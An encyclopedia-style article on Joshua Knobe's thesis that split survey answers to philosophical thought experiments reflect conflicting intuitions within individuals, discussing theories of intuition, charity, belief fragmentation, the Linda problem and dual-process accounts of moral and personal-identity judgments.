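# Conflicting intuitions within one person, and how to detect them

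## Split answers and what could explain them

Conflicting intuitions are contrary intuitions that one person has about the same case. Philosophers often test theories against imaginary cases, and people give opposite answers about many of the best-known ones. These people may see the case differently, or each of them may feel pulled both ways and have to pick an answer. A survey that records only the final answer cannot show which. Researchers in experimental philosophy have run such surveys for about twenty years, and divided results are among their most common findings.

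In *Conflicting Intuitions*, the Yale philosopher Joshua Knobe (2026) discusses an example from the philosophy of law. Loud parties are keeping people in a town awake, so the town forbids anyone who lives within 50 feet of another person to make music at home after midnight. Late one night, a woman comes home to her apartment and sings a little song to herself, almost inaudibly. Did she violate the rule?

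She did if we go by the wording, but it seems she did not if we go by the purpose, which was to let people sleep. Legal philosophers call the first answer textualist and the second purposivist, and have long argued over which is right. Knobe reports having had both intuitions on first hearing the case. After learning some of the arguments, Knobe began to believe that one side was correct, but still had both intuitions.

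### Intuition, belief and response

That report already contains two different mental states, an intuition and a belief, and a survey adds a response, which is distinct from both. A person has an intuition about a case when the case strikes them, without conscious reasoning, as having a certain answer. Philosophers disagree about what kind of state this is, but the rough definition is enough for reading a survey. A belief is what the person takes to be true, and it may conflict with the intuition. In Knobe's example, a philosopher of language hears an English sentence and immediately has the intuition that it is true, then reflects on it and concludes that it is not. A response is the answer the person gives or selects in a study.

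A survey answer is a piece of behaviour, and an intuition is at most one of the things that influence it. Others are the background beliefs a person brings to the story, guesses about what the researchers want to know, and the ordinary habits of conversation. Cullen (2009), in *Survey-Driven Romanticism*, accuses many experimental philosophers of treating survey answers as readouts of intuitions.

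Cullen cites a study by the survey researcher Norbert Schwarz, who asked people how successful they had been in life. On a scale from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number below the midpoint. On a scale from −5 to +5, with the same labels at each end, only 13% did. The low-end label, "not at all successful", can mean a lack of successes or the presence of failures, and the negative numbers suggested failures.

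The same gap can occur in the singing case. One person ticks "yes, she violated the rule" because that is their only intuition about the case. Another has both intuitions, decides that the rule's wording should take priority, and ticks the same box. A third thinks the singer is innocent but ticks it too, because they think the researcher is asking for the strict legal answer.

### What a split looks like

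The story of the singer is a thought experiment. In a thought experiment, we usually picture a situation, let it run or do something to it, see what happens, and draw a conclusion (*Thought Experiments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996). Experimental philosophers turn this into a questionnaire, in which participants typically read a short story, or vignette, and answer one or more questions about it (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, *Experimental Philosophy*, 2026). Often the question is a forced choice between two opposed answers, so someone who has both intuitions can't report both.

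Knobe uses the term "split responses" for the pattern in which a substantial share of a sample gives one answer and a substantial share gives the opposite. Free will is a large example. The debate is about determinism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes roughly as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Compatibilists hold that people could still act freely if determinism were true, and incompatibilists deny this.

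Hannikainen, Machery, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility*, surveyed people in twenty countries and sixteen languages. Their vignette describes a universe in which past events completely cause whatever happens next. When a man named John decides to have vegetable soup for lunch, that decision had to happen, given everything that came before it. Another man, Bill, wants to be with his secretary, and he sets up a bomb that kills his wife and three children while he is away on business. Participants were asked to answer yes or no to whether Bill acted freely when he killed them.

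Knobe gives 5,268 participants for this result, but that is the whole survey. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two stories, and 2,381 read the one about Bill. Of those, 736 (31%) failed a comprehension question by saying that earlier events had not brought the murder about and that it did not have to happen. Hannikainen and colleagues reasonably left them out of the main analysis, since someone who imagines an undetermined universe is not judging the case at issue. Among the 1,645 who remained, 47% said that Bill acted freely (95% confidence interval 44% to 49%).

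The other story shows that questions about freedom don't always divide people so evenly. Scientists have implanted a chip in Martin's brain and will use it to make him kill his friend if he decides not to. Martin decides on his own to kill the friend, so the scientists never step in. 82% of those who understood the story said he acted freely.

The balance also shifts with how researchers put the question. In a 2007 experiment that Sytsma and colleagues describe, Shaun Nichols and Knobe gave 41 people an account of a deterministic universe. Some then had to say whether anyone in it could be fully morally responsible, and 86% answered no. Others read about a particular man in that universe who murders his family, and only 28% denied that he was fully responsible. A figure of 47% from one story and one question therefore doesn't measure how many compatibilists there are.

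Knobe finds that responses are split on the traditional problems that experimental philosophers have studied, with no view overwhelmingly favoured on any of them. These problems include whether a machine copy of a person would feel pain and whether someone whose character changes completely is still the same person.

### Five explanations

If half of a sample says the singer violated the rule and half says she did not, at least five things could explain the split. They differ in what they imply about any one respondent, such as someone who ticked "yes".

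1. Different people have different intuitions: this respondent has the intuition that the singer violated the rule and no intuition that she did not.
2. Individuals have conflicting intuitions: this respondent has both intuitions about the singer and had to choose between them.
3. People answer carelessly or at random: this respondent's tick reflects no intuition or belief about the singer and could as easily have gone in the other box.
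4. People change their minds: this respondent had only one intuition or belief at the moment of answering, but had the contrary one earlier or will have it later.
5. People read the question in two senses: this respondent may agree with those who ticked "no" about everything the singer did, and have taken "violate the rule" to mean something different.

These explanations can all apply to the same sample, in different proportions, and the boundaries between them are not perfectly sharp. Someone whose intuition flips every few seconds is changing their mind repeatedly, but they might find this hard to distinguish from having both intuitions at once. Someone who notices two senses of the question may lean towards "yes" in one sense and "no" in the other without contradicting themselves.

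The percentages don't show which of the five explanations is right. Suppose 100 people answer the question about Bill, and 47 say that he acted freely. It may be that 47 people have only the intuition that he did and 53 have only the intuition that he didn't. It could equally be that all 100 have both intuitions and 47 of them decided that he acted freely. If all 100 answered by tossing a coin, the result would often be close to 47 too.

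The answers about Martin in the free-will survey give some evidence about how many people answered at random. About half of any random answerers would have said that he did not act freely, and only 18% of the whole group said so. Random answerers can therefore have made up at most about 36% of the group, and only if everyone else said "freely", which is unlikely. This limit does not apply to Bill's story, which was harder to follow and may have drawn more guesses. Nearly one in three readers failed the check on Bill's story, compared with about one in eight on Martin's. Still, it would be odd if a sample that mostly answered in earnest about Martin had just guessed about Bill.

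Misreading is clearly possible, since many participants missed that Bill's universe was deterministic. Excluding them deals with that mistake, but it doesn't show what the others took "freely" to mean. They may have thought it meant that nobody forced Bill, for example, or that events could have gone another way. The survey can't show whether people changed their minds, because each participant answered the question about freedom only once. Cullen notes that Edouard Machery and colleagues had already raised the possibility in 2004 that individuals have one intuition on some occasions and a conflicting one on others.

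Differences between groups give the most natural support to the explanation that people have different intuitions. The same 2004 study asked people in the United States and Hong Kong about a character who knows only one thing about the mathematician Gödel, that he proved a certain theorem. In the story, another man proved it and Gödel took the credit. Participants were asked whom the character is talking about when he says "Gödel". According to Sytsma and colleagues, 56.5% of the Western participants chose the man who took the credit, compared with 31.5% of the East Asian participants. Direct replications have had mixed results, although the difference reappeared when researchers used a clearer version of the question. Researchers sharply dispute how common such differences are. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (2021), Stich and Machery charged that an earlier paper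 by Knobe relied on a "radically misleading" portrait of the research.

Even a solid group difference in responses doesn't establish that the groups have different intuitions. Hannikainen and colleagues gave their participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems in which the answer that springs to mind is wrong. People who scored higher were somewhat less likely to say that Bill acted freely (a correlation of −0.16). This correlation fits two explanations. Reflective people may lack the intuition that he was free, or they may have it too but respond differently when it conflicts with a contrary intuition. Knobe finds the second explanation more natural.

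### What Knobe claims

Knobe's thesis is that split responses among ordinary people with no training in philosophy are "primarily a matter of individual people having conflicting intuitions" before they settle on an answer. Knobe allows for exceptions and thinks it almost certain that in some cases different people have different intuitions, for instance when only those who know a certain scientific fact would have a given intuition at all.

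The thesis is also limited to questions that philosophers have long debated, where some defended one answer and others its rival, and where recognisably the same two positions remain many years later. Examples include the debate between compatibilism and incompatibilism and the dispute over whether there are objective moral truths. The vast majority of philosophers agree that it is wrong to torture innocent children, so Knobe doesn't predict that people will have conflicting intuitions about that question.

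If the thesis is right, psychologists who ask why half of a sample has one intuition and half has the other have been looking for the wrong kind of explanation. They would need to explain why the same person has both. Their task would also be smaller in one respect, because what produces the two intuitions may be quite separate from what leads a person to choose one answer. A complete theory of how people come to have intuitions about the singer could therefore fail to predict who answers "yes".

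Knobe rates the evidence for all this as "moderate" and calls it rather limited and unsystematic. None of the studies under review was presented as a test of the thesis, so Knobe has to infer support from experiments that other people ran for other reasons. More direct tests now exist. Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, posted the abstract of a lecture by Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen on two studies of fifteen thought experiments. One study used people's own reports of conflict, and the other used the path of the computer mouse as they answered.

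## Whether one mind can hold two contrary intuitions at once

If Knobe is right, many people who read about the singer have both intuitions about whether she violated the rule. Whether anyone can have both at the same moment depends partly on what an intuition is, which the rough definition doesn't settle. Philosophers have made the definition more precise in three ways, and contrary intuitions are much easier to have under some of the resulting definitions than under others.

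### Three accounts of intuition

David Lewis wrote that our intuitions are "simply opinions". On this account, someone who has the intuition that the singer violated the rule believes that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) also describes narrower versions. Some philosophers count a belief as an intuition only if the person did not consciously infer it from another belief. Kirk Ludwig requires that the belief come solely from the person's competence with the concepts involved.

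A contrary pair would then be a pair of contradictory beliefs. People often have inconsistent beliefs without noticing. Someone can believe that a meeting is on the 12th and that it is on a Thursday, and not realise that the 12th is a Friday. But a person who feels torn about the singer has noticed the conflict, and it is harder to see how they could keep believing both things. This may be impossible on Ludwig's version, because if competence with a concept guarantees that the resulting beliefs are true, two contradictory beliefs can't both come from it.

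Paradoxes are a problem for all these versions. On one plausible definition, a paradox is a set of claims that are each intuitive but can't all be true. Someone who works out which claim to reject may still find it intuitive. Before working it out, they may suspend belief about all the claims while still finding each one intuitive. So it seems that people can have intuitions without the matching beliefs, and that one person's intuitions can be inconsistent with each other.

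Peter van Inwagen suggests that some intuitions are tendencies "that make certain beliefs attractive to us" without making us accept them. Ernest Sosa's view is more restrictive because it requires the inclination to come merely from understanding the claim. He calls intuitions "attractions to assent", which Chudnoff considers close enough to inclinations. Timothy Williamson allows intuitions to be either beliefs or inclinations, and reports being aware of nothing more than a "conscious inclination to believe".

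Contrary inclinations are common. A person can be inclined to take a job and also inclined to turn it down. The inclination account may make contrary intuitions too easy to have. Suppose that whenever a reader thought about the rule's wording, they would believe the singer violated it, and whenever they thought about its purpose, they would believe the opposite. The reader has both dispositions even while asleep, yet might never feel pulled both ways, because they think about either the wording or the purpose, never both at once. Critics of the account make a similar point about single intuitions. A driver in heavy traffic may be disposed to believe an axiom of set theory without having an intuition about it.

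George Bealer, John Bengson and Elijah Chudnoff regard an intuition as a conscious state of its own kind, neither a belief nor an inclination. Bealer calls it an "intellectual seeming", which on Hunt's summary is similar to the way things seem to our senses. His example is one of de Morgan's laws in logic, for instance that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B". When we first read it, it often seems neither true nor false, but after a moment's reflection it just seems true. Bengson and Chudnoff describe the state slightly differently, as one in which a claim is presented to us as true.

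A contrary pair would then consist of two experiences at the same time, one in which "she violated the rule" seems true and one in which "she did not" seems true. We can say that someone has both without contradicting ourselves, just as we can say that two witnesses gave opposite testimony. But there is some reason to doubt that human minds can have both, since we don't normally see two lines as equal and as unequal at once. One possible exception in vision is that, after staring at a waterfall, people often see the rocks beside it as moving and yet as staying where they are.

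Knobe's thesis is therefore close to trivial if intuitions are loosely defined as inclinations, but it is a substantial claim about people's minds on Bealer's account. The thesis looks weakest if Lewis was right, because half the participants may then be contradicting themselves.

### Two intuitions, or an intuition and a belief

When someone says that they are torn about the singer, they could be in any of these states:

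- It seems to them that she violated the rule, and it also seems to them that she did not.
- It seems to them that both are true together, so that she violated the rule and did not violate it.
- They believe that she violated the rule, while it seems to them that she did not.

Only the first state on this list is a case of conflicting intuitions, and a person can be in it without being in the second. Someone considering a lottery with a thousand tickets may feel of each ticket that it will lose, without feeling that every ticket will lose. According to Knobe, a person considering a thought experiment could likewise have an intuition for each answer and also the intuition that both cannot be true. That would help explain why such cases are puzzling, since someone comfortable with both answers together would have less to be puzzled about.

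The Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual example of a belief that goes against how things seem. Two lines have the same length, but one has fins pointing outwards at its ends and the other has fins pointing inwards, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after we have measured both lines and become certain that they are equal.

Something similar happens with judgements. Ferreira and Garcia Marques (2006) describe a choice between two urns, where drawing a red ball wins $100. One urn has 10 balls, one of them red, giving a 10% chance of winning. The other has 100 balls, eight of them red, giving an 8% chance. Many people who know the odds still have a compelling desire to draw from the larger urn. Shelly Kagan has suggested that some moral intuitions could also keep their appeal after we learn that they are mistaken.

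But these examples don't establish that people can have two contrary intuitions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the viewer believes the lines are equal because of a ruler, but they never look equal. Likewise, a legal argument may convince someone that the singer violated the rule while they still have the intuition that she didn't. That person has one intuition and a belief that conflicts with it. They might well describe themselves as torn, so a researcher can't assume that people have two contrary intuitions just because they say they feel torn.

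The illusion shows that, at least in vision, a seeming can survive strong evidence against it. This weakens one reason for thinking that contrary intuitions are impossible, namely that the mind drops a seeming as soon as it meets such evidence. If the look of the lines can survive measurement, then perhaps an intuition about the singer can survive a contrary intuition, which is far less conclusive than a measurement. This is only an analogy, and intuitions may depend on our other beliefs more than the apparent length of a line does.

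### The argument from charity

Another reason for doubt comes from the philosophy of language. W. V. Quine recommended a "principle of charity" for translators, who should avoid translating people's words in such a way that they come out contradictory or absurd. If a translation makes speakers sound very silly, it is more likely that the translation is bad. Allen, Fischer and Engelhardt (2026), in *Direct or Indirect Realism?*, take up the same worry about questionnaires, because they had found that some people agree with two incompatible accounts of how vision works. For the singer, the argument would go like this:

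1. Someone who sincerely agrees that the singer violated the rule, and sincerely agrees that she did not, appears to believe a flat contradiction.
2. The people who answer these questions are competent thinkers.
3. We should not credit competent thinkers with believing flat contradictions if we can understand their answers in another way.
4. We can understand these answers in another way. The person may have been careless, changed their mind between the two questions, or understood "violated" in two senses.
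5. Therefore, we should explain the apparent agreement away.

This argument is about beliefs, so it applies directly to intuitions only if intuitions are beliefs, as Lewis thought. Nobody is irrational for seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, and on Bealer's account a person need not be irrational for having two contrary intuitions either. Charity may even count in Knobe's favour here. When someone agrees with both statements, it is more charitable to suppose that they were reporting two contrary intuitions than that they believed a contradiction. But this is one more interpretation of the answers to weigh against those in premise 4.

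Premise 3 is also open to challenge. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, distinguish five levels of strictness for the principle of charity. At level one, the mildest, we don't assume in advance that people are irrational. At level two, we don't especially favour the interpretation that they are. At level three, we don't judge people to be irrational unless we have an empirically justified account of what they are doing when they depart from the standard of rationality. Level four requires overwhelming evidence for that judgment, and at level five we never interpret anyone as irrational. They defend level three and reject levels four and five.

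Their main argument is that we learn what people mean from a great many sentences, not just from the puzzling one. If someone uses "not" and "and" normally all day and then contradicts themselves about one subject, it is at least as plausible that they are inconsistent about it as that we have misunderstood "not". One of their examples is a passage in the *Logic* where Hegel says that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. Hegel was deliberately challenging the principle of contradiction, so a charitable translator who removed the contradiction would get him wrong.

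Quine also pointed out that in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, which could suggest that a person who believed a contradiction would have to believe everything. Thagard and Nisbett reply that nobody has to draw every inference that logic permits. An inconsistency might affect only one part of a person's thinking.

At level three, then, a researcher may conclude that people have contrary beliefs about the singer, but needs more evidence than their agreement with both statements. The researcher must also explain how they came to have both beliefs, with some evidence for the explanation. Allen and colleagues accept this requirement for their own work, and it seems reasonable for intuitions as well. Without it, we could credit people with conflicting intuitions whenever their answers were muddled.

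### Beliefs stored apart

One possible explanation, from Bendaña and Mandelbaum's *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), is that people store their beliefs in separate "fragments" that they can access independently and normally update one at a time. The paper contrasts this with a single web of belief, in which a change to any belief leads to whatever adjustments are needed to keep the whole consistent. On the fragmentation theory, holding both "the singer violated the rule" and "the singer did not violate the rule" triggers revision if they are in the same fragment, but need not if they are in different ones.

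Lewis admitted to having had inconsistent beliefs about the directions of the streets and the railroad in Princeton. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite experimental evidence. When a dog has learned in one room to expect food after a bell, experimenters can take it to another room and ring the bell without food until it stops salivating. Back in the original room, it salivates at the bell again. Humans show the same kind of effect, which researchers have found after as many as 160 trials of unlearning. A natural explanation is that the training in the other room created or changed a different fragment, leaving the original association intact.

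Allen and colleagues review studies that are closer to the questions philosophers ask. In some, people judged scientific statements as fast as they could. Adults who had learned the science were slower to judge a statement correctly when it clashed with a naive theory of the subject, and more likely to get it wrong under time pressure. This suggests that they still had the naive theory alongside the scientific one. In other studies, people gave a biological explanation of death in a secular setting and a supernatural one in a religious setting.

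Norby objects in *Against fragmentation* that where philosophers usually invoke fragments, the word does not refer to anything psychological. Saying "these beliefs are in different fragments" may then just be another way of saying that the beliefs conflict, which explains nothing and wouldn't satisfy Thagard and Nisbett. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are less vulnerable to this objection because they predict that changing some irrelevant feature of the situation should change which information people access, and therefore how they respond. To apply the theory to the singer, someone would have to say in advance which features of the situation bring out which answer.

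Even if fragmentation is real, it doesn't by itself explain how a person can have two contrary intuitions at once, which is what Knobe needs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that contrary beliefs can coexist because they don't have to guide a person's action and reasoning at the same time. Reasoning from both at once, they write, "borders on incoherence". They ask how you would manage your hygiene if you believed that your bathtub both was and wasn't full of snakes. So the simplest prediction for the singer case is that a person accesses one fragment today and has one intuition, and perhaps accesses the other next week. To produce a conflict, the story would have to activate both fragments together. That is not far-fetched, since the story mentions both the wording of the rule and the loud parties that led to it, but it goes beyond the theory.

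### Sloman's criterion and the Linda problem

Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, says several experiments can be interpreted as showing that people "can simultaneously believe two contradictory answers to the same reasoning problem". He calls this Criterion S and uses it as evidence for two systems of reasoning, one that works by association and one that follows rules. This division is a version of the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) describe as ancient in origin.

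The best-known example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 80% to 90% choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

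Sloman reports that he can follow and accept this argument while still sensing that the feminist bank teller is more likely. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had the same experience and described "a little homunculus in my head" that kept jumping up and down in protest.

Sloman, however, uses "belief" to mean any "propensity, feeling, or conviction that a response is appropriate", even one too weak to act on. This covers intuitions and inclinations, so a person can meet Criterion S without believing a contradiction in the ordinary sense. But a person can also meet it with only one intuition, the wrong one, if they have been argued into the correct answer. Such a person is like someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler. To have conflicting intuitions about Linda, they would need to find the correct answer intuitive as well. Perhaps many people do once someone points out that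 feminist bank tellers are a kind of bank teller, but we can't tell from Gould's remark.

Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-System Hypothesis*, argues that Sloman hasn't shown that the two answers are present at the same time. Sloman had asked a very small sample, five colleagues in one department, whether their experience of the Linda problem was more like the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists, or like the Necker cube, a drawing whose front face seems to switch. All five chose the Müller-Lyer illusion. Mugg replies that theorists are not naive subjects and that behavioural evidence from ordinary participants would be better.

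Mugg proposes an experiment on people who got the Linda problem wrong. Researchers would explain the mistake to half of them and tell the other half about an unrelated fallacy. Everyone would then do the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour in which colour words are printed. If those who now accept the correct answer are still suppressing the old one, the effort should make them slower or less accurate. A positive result would be interesting, but being told about their mistake might also distract people for other reasons. The result would also leave open whether the correct answer had become intuitive to them or was just something they now believed.

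In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) raise a different objection. Some 30% to 40% of people seem to take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not active in the feminist movement. On that reading, she can be more likely to be a feminist bank teller. About another 18% seem to judge how likely Linda is to be a feminist given that she is a bank teller. When these people accept the experimenter's argument but still feel that their original answer was right, they may be correct both times, because they have answered two different questions.

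Gigerenzer and Regier also discuss the three doors problem. There is a prize behind one of three doors. You choose door A, the host opens door C to reveal a goat, and you may switch to door B. Whether you should switch depends on how you assume the host decides which door to open, and there are good reasons for either answer under different assumptions. Gigerenzer and Regier conclude that we don't need two reasoning systems to explain why people are drawn to both answers, though they think many people meet Criterion S here. Sloman and the five colleagues had thought that the answers alternate in this problem, as in the Necker cube. Because experts disagree about what it is like to think about a single puzzle, we should be careful with anyone's impression that two answers were present at once.

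So Gigerenzer and Regier mainly object to Sloman's explanation of the conflict, except where ambiguity means there was no conflict to explain. Mugg's objection matters more for Knobe, and so far it stands.

### Whether both can be strong

Two contrary intuitions could coexist and both be faint, but Knobe describes people as drawn towards exact opposites, which suggests that the intuitions are stronger than that. If intuitions are beliefs that come in degrees, there is a limit to how strong both can be in a rational person. Someone who is 90% confident that the singer violated the rule should be 10% confident that she did not, and becoming more confident of either should make them less confident of the other.

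Two contrary inclinations can both be strong, because their strengths don't have to add up to a fixed total. Seemings have no obvious fixed total either. The urn case shows that an intuition can remain compelling to a person who is certain that it is wrong, so its strength does not simply depend on how confident the person is of the opposite. But the case can't show how two intuitions affect each other. Knobe mentions a possible mechanism that stops one mental process as soon as another finishes, in which case a person would have only one of the two intuitions. A milder mechanism might allow both intuitions but weaken each. All of these possibilities are coherent, and which one is true may vary from case to case.

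A common kind of question asks people to choose a point on a single scale, such as a seven-point scale from "she definitely did not violate the rule" to "she definitely did". People with two strong contrary intuitions, two faint ones or none at all might all choose 4. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask separately how strongly they felt drawn to each answer.

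## The argument from opposing mental processes

Even if one person can have two contrary intuitions at once, we need some reason to think that many people do. Knobe finds one in theories that psychologists and philosophers had already proposed to explain split responses. According to these theories, two different processes in the mind deal with the same case and tend to give opposite results. The theories don't say that some people have one process and the rest have the other, because they take everyone to have both. Knobe's argument goes roughly like this:

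1. Each person has a mental process that tends to produce one intuition about the case and another process that tends to produce the contrary intuition.
2. Both processes usually run to completion.
3. Therefore, each person usually has both intuitions.

The first premise needs evidence beyond the split itself. The conclusion follows only if the second premise means that each process ends in its own intuition, not just that both processes finish. A process could finish and pass its result to another process without the case ever seeming to the person to have that answer.

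In the singer's case, one proposed process relies on the concrete features of what she did, and the other on the value behind the rule. Theories about morality and personal identity propose quite different pairs of processes.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. A large majority of people would sacrifice the one person in the first version, but a small minority would in the second.

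Philosophers call refusing to push characteristically deontological, because it treats some acts as wrong in themselves, and choosing to push characteristically utilitarian, because it goes by which result is best. The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes the refusal to an automatic emotional reaction and the choice to push to controlled reasoning. Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, keeps two processes but objects to describing them as emotion and reasoning. The "reasoning" process needs emotion too, because knowing that five is more than one can't move anyone to act unless they also care about the lives. The "emotional" process has to handle a good deal of information to distinguish pushing someone from flipping a switch.

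On Cushman's account, one process values an act by its predicted consequences. It favours pushing the man off the bridge because one person would die rather than five. The other process values the act itself, based on past rewards and punishments. It opposes pushing him because pushing someone off a bridge has a very low value of this kind, whatever the consequences.

Cushman takes the distinction from machine learning, where the two kinds of algorithm are called model-based and model-free. A model-based learner keeps a record of which act leads to which result, and searches it for the best sequence of acts. A model-free learner stores only a number for each act in each situation. If the stored value of an act is 1.3 and the act then brings a reward of 2.0, the value moves part of the way, perhaps to 1.5. An act can also gain value by leading to another act that already has a high value,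 so the learner can learn to take the first step of a long route without any record of where the route goes.

Rats seem to have both systems. In some experiments, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in food, and then immediately return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, which suggests that pressing has kept its value even though the food has not. Under other conditions it presses less, as if it connects the lever with food it no longer wants.

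Cushman describes an experiment in which people performed pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar harmless movements. Nobody expected any harm, so a process that looks only at predicted consequences can't easily explain the reaction.

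In later studies, people rated how upset they would feel about acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Those who expected to be more upset were more likely to reject the utilitarian answer in moral dilemmas, even when two years separated the tasks. How upset they expected to be at seeing a footballer break a leg predicted their answers weakly or not at all. This supports the idea of a separate value for acts, but it also shows that the value is stronger in some people than in others. People may therefore disagree about the footbridge partly because one of the intuitions varies in strength, even if nearly everyone has it to some degree.

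The brain evidence for this family of theories is more doubtful. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, points out that one proposal, in which one prefrontal area handles utilitarian reasoning and another handles control, relies on two unpublished sources. Cushman's case for two kinds of value doesn't depend on that proposal.

A bigger problem for Knobe's use of the theory is that Cushman says model-based algorithms correspond to "what we ordinarily recognize as reasoning". If someone consciously works out that pushing would mean four fewer deaths, the result is a reasoned belief and not an intuition, so that person is in the same position as someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines. But the sum is so easy that people may intuitively see the better outcome as a reason to push. *Dual processes and moral conflict* (Białek and De Neys, 2017) reports evidence that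 people who give deontological answers are also intuitively sensitive to utilitarian considerations. If that is right, the theory can account for two intuitions, at least where the consequences are this simple.

### Thick and thin conceptions of the self

In a story Knobe discusses, a spike accidentally goes through the head of a kind man named Phineas, and the person who exists afterwards is cruel and irresponsible. Participants rate how far they agree that this person isn't really Phineas at all, and their responses are split. Knobe explains the split with a theory Shaun Nichols proposed in 2014. On a "thick" conception, a self is closely tied to certain properties, such as its character, so Phineas may be gone. On a "thin" conception, a self isn't tied to any properties, so Phineas can survive a change of character, and it makes sense to say that you could have been a mosquito in a previous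 life.

Nichols traces the two conceptions to two kinds of memory. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, including knowledge of what we are like. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) compares such knowledge to knowing that 2 + 2 = 4, because we don't relive the moment we learned it. Episodic memory brings back a particular event as something we experienced.

*How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, including Nichols, reviews the evidence. Some people with brain damage can't remember a single episode from their past but still know their own personality traits. Conversely, when we remember an event from childhood, it seems to have happened to us, however different our traits were then.

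Surveys also elicit both conceptions. In one study, over 80% of participants rejected the claim that a future person could be them without having any of their memories. In another question, participants imagined an operation that would permanently remove their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful shots. They overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain".

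Tierney and colleagues then tried to change how people thought about themselves. Some participants read that a person's core identity changes a great deal around the end of college, and others read that it stays much the same. Those who read about change thought they deserved less punishment for cheating in an exam a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago. The text also had no significant effect on how anxious they felt about a future root canal. With only 132 people divided among four conditions, the study could have missed a modest effect on anxiety, but the result fits the idea that we use the thin conception when we imagine future pain.

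This makes it plausible that people have two ways of thinking about the self. It doesn't establish that both are active when someone reads about Phineas, because the studies found the two conceptions by asking different questions. The philosopher Theodore Sider, whom Tierney and colleagues quote, wrote that we seem "capable of having either of two intuitions" about a related puzzle, but someone could be capable of either without ever having both at once.

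The theory also doesn't fully fit the story. Episodic memory presents events from the rememberer's own point of view, but a participant reads about Phineas from the outside and has no memories of being him. Nichols could reply that the thin conception starts with our own memories and that we then apply it to other people. That seems reasonable, but he would then need to explain when we apply it.

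### If one process stops the other

The split might depend on which process finishes first in each person, if the first to finish shuts down the other. Knobe accepts that this is coherent but calls it an "ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis", meaning an extra assumption whose only purpose is to avoid predicting conflict. The assumption would also fit badly with Cushman's theory. People choose well partly because they can use both kinds of value, and they would lose that advantage if they stopped thinking about consequences whenever an act had a stored value.

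This reply works against a mechanism that always stops the second process. But Knobe's second premise is that both processes *usually* finish, and one of them might often fail to finish for ordinary reasons. Cushman stresses that predicting consequences takes a lot of computation, because the number of possibilities grows quickly with the number of acts and situations. We can compare a few mortgages by working through the results, but we can't do the same for every difference between two houses. The footbridge case needs almost no searching, so both processes could easily finish there. In a story with a long and uncertain chain of consequences, the process that predicts them might not finish.

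The two systems also influence each other. Cushman cites evidence that model-free learning helps control which information enters working memory. If so, a strong aversion to pushing might keep some people from thinking much about the five workers. Nobody has shown that this happens in the footbridge case, but assuming it wouldn't be ad hoc, since it builds on something the theory already includes.

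A brain-imaging study by Hutcherson and colleagues (2015), *Emotional and Utilitarian Appraisals of Moral Dilemmas Are Encoded in Separate Areas*, bears on this more directly. Participants rated possible acts first for how they felt about them and then for their costs and benefits. According to a summary by the medical publisher NEJM, there were 28 participants, and the acts included forcibly removing organs from a child. Participants then made difficult moral judgements about combinations of the acts. Their brain activity was consistent with a model in which people make the two appraisals independently and in parallel.

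Neither appraisal stops the other in such a model, so the result is evidence against the stopping mechanism, though perhaps not strong evidence. The participants had already rated each act in both ways before they faced the dilemmas, so they had more reason than ordinary survey participants to keep both appraisals in mind.

### If the mind combines them first

The same study raises another difficulty for Knobe. In the model that Hutcherson and colleagues favour, the two appraisals go to an area at the front of the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which combines them into one overall moral value. Both processes could then finish every time, and a person might still feel only the combined result.

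*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of this kind. It suggests that the mind gives a weight to each conflicting value, uses the weights to rank every possible solution by how right it is, and picks the highest-ranked solution that is available. This happens unconsciously, and the person simply feels that one option is the most right.

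They tested the theory with a dilemma about a war. Country A is certain to win but must decide how. If it uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die but almost no civilians will. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, the enemy will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose something in between. The 1,745 participants answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered them again after the scenario changed who had supported the war or volunteered for it. The researchers asked them to answer with what they felt was morally right, even if they thought something else.

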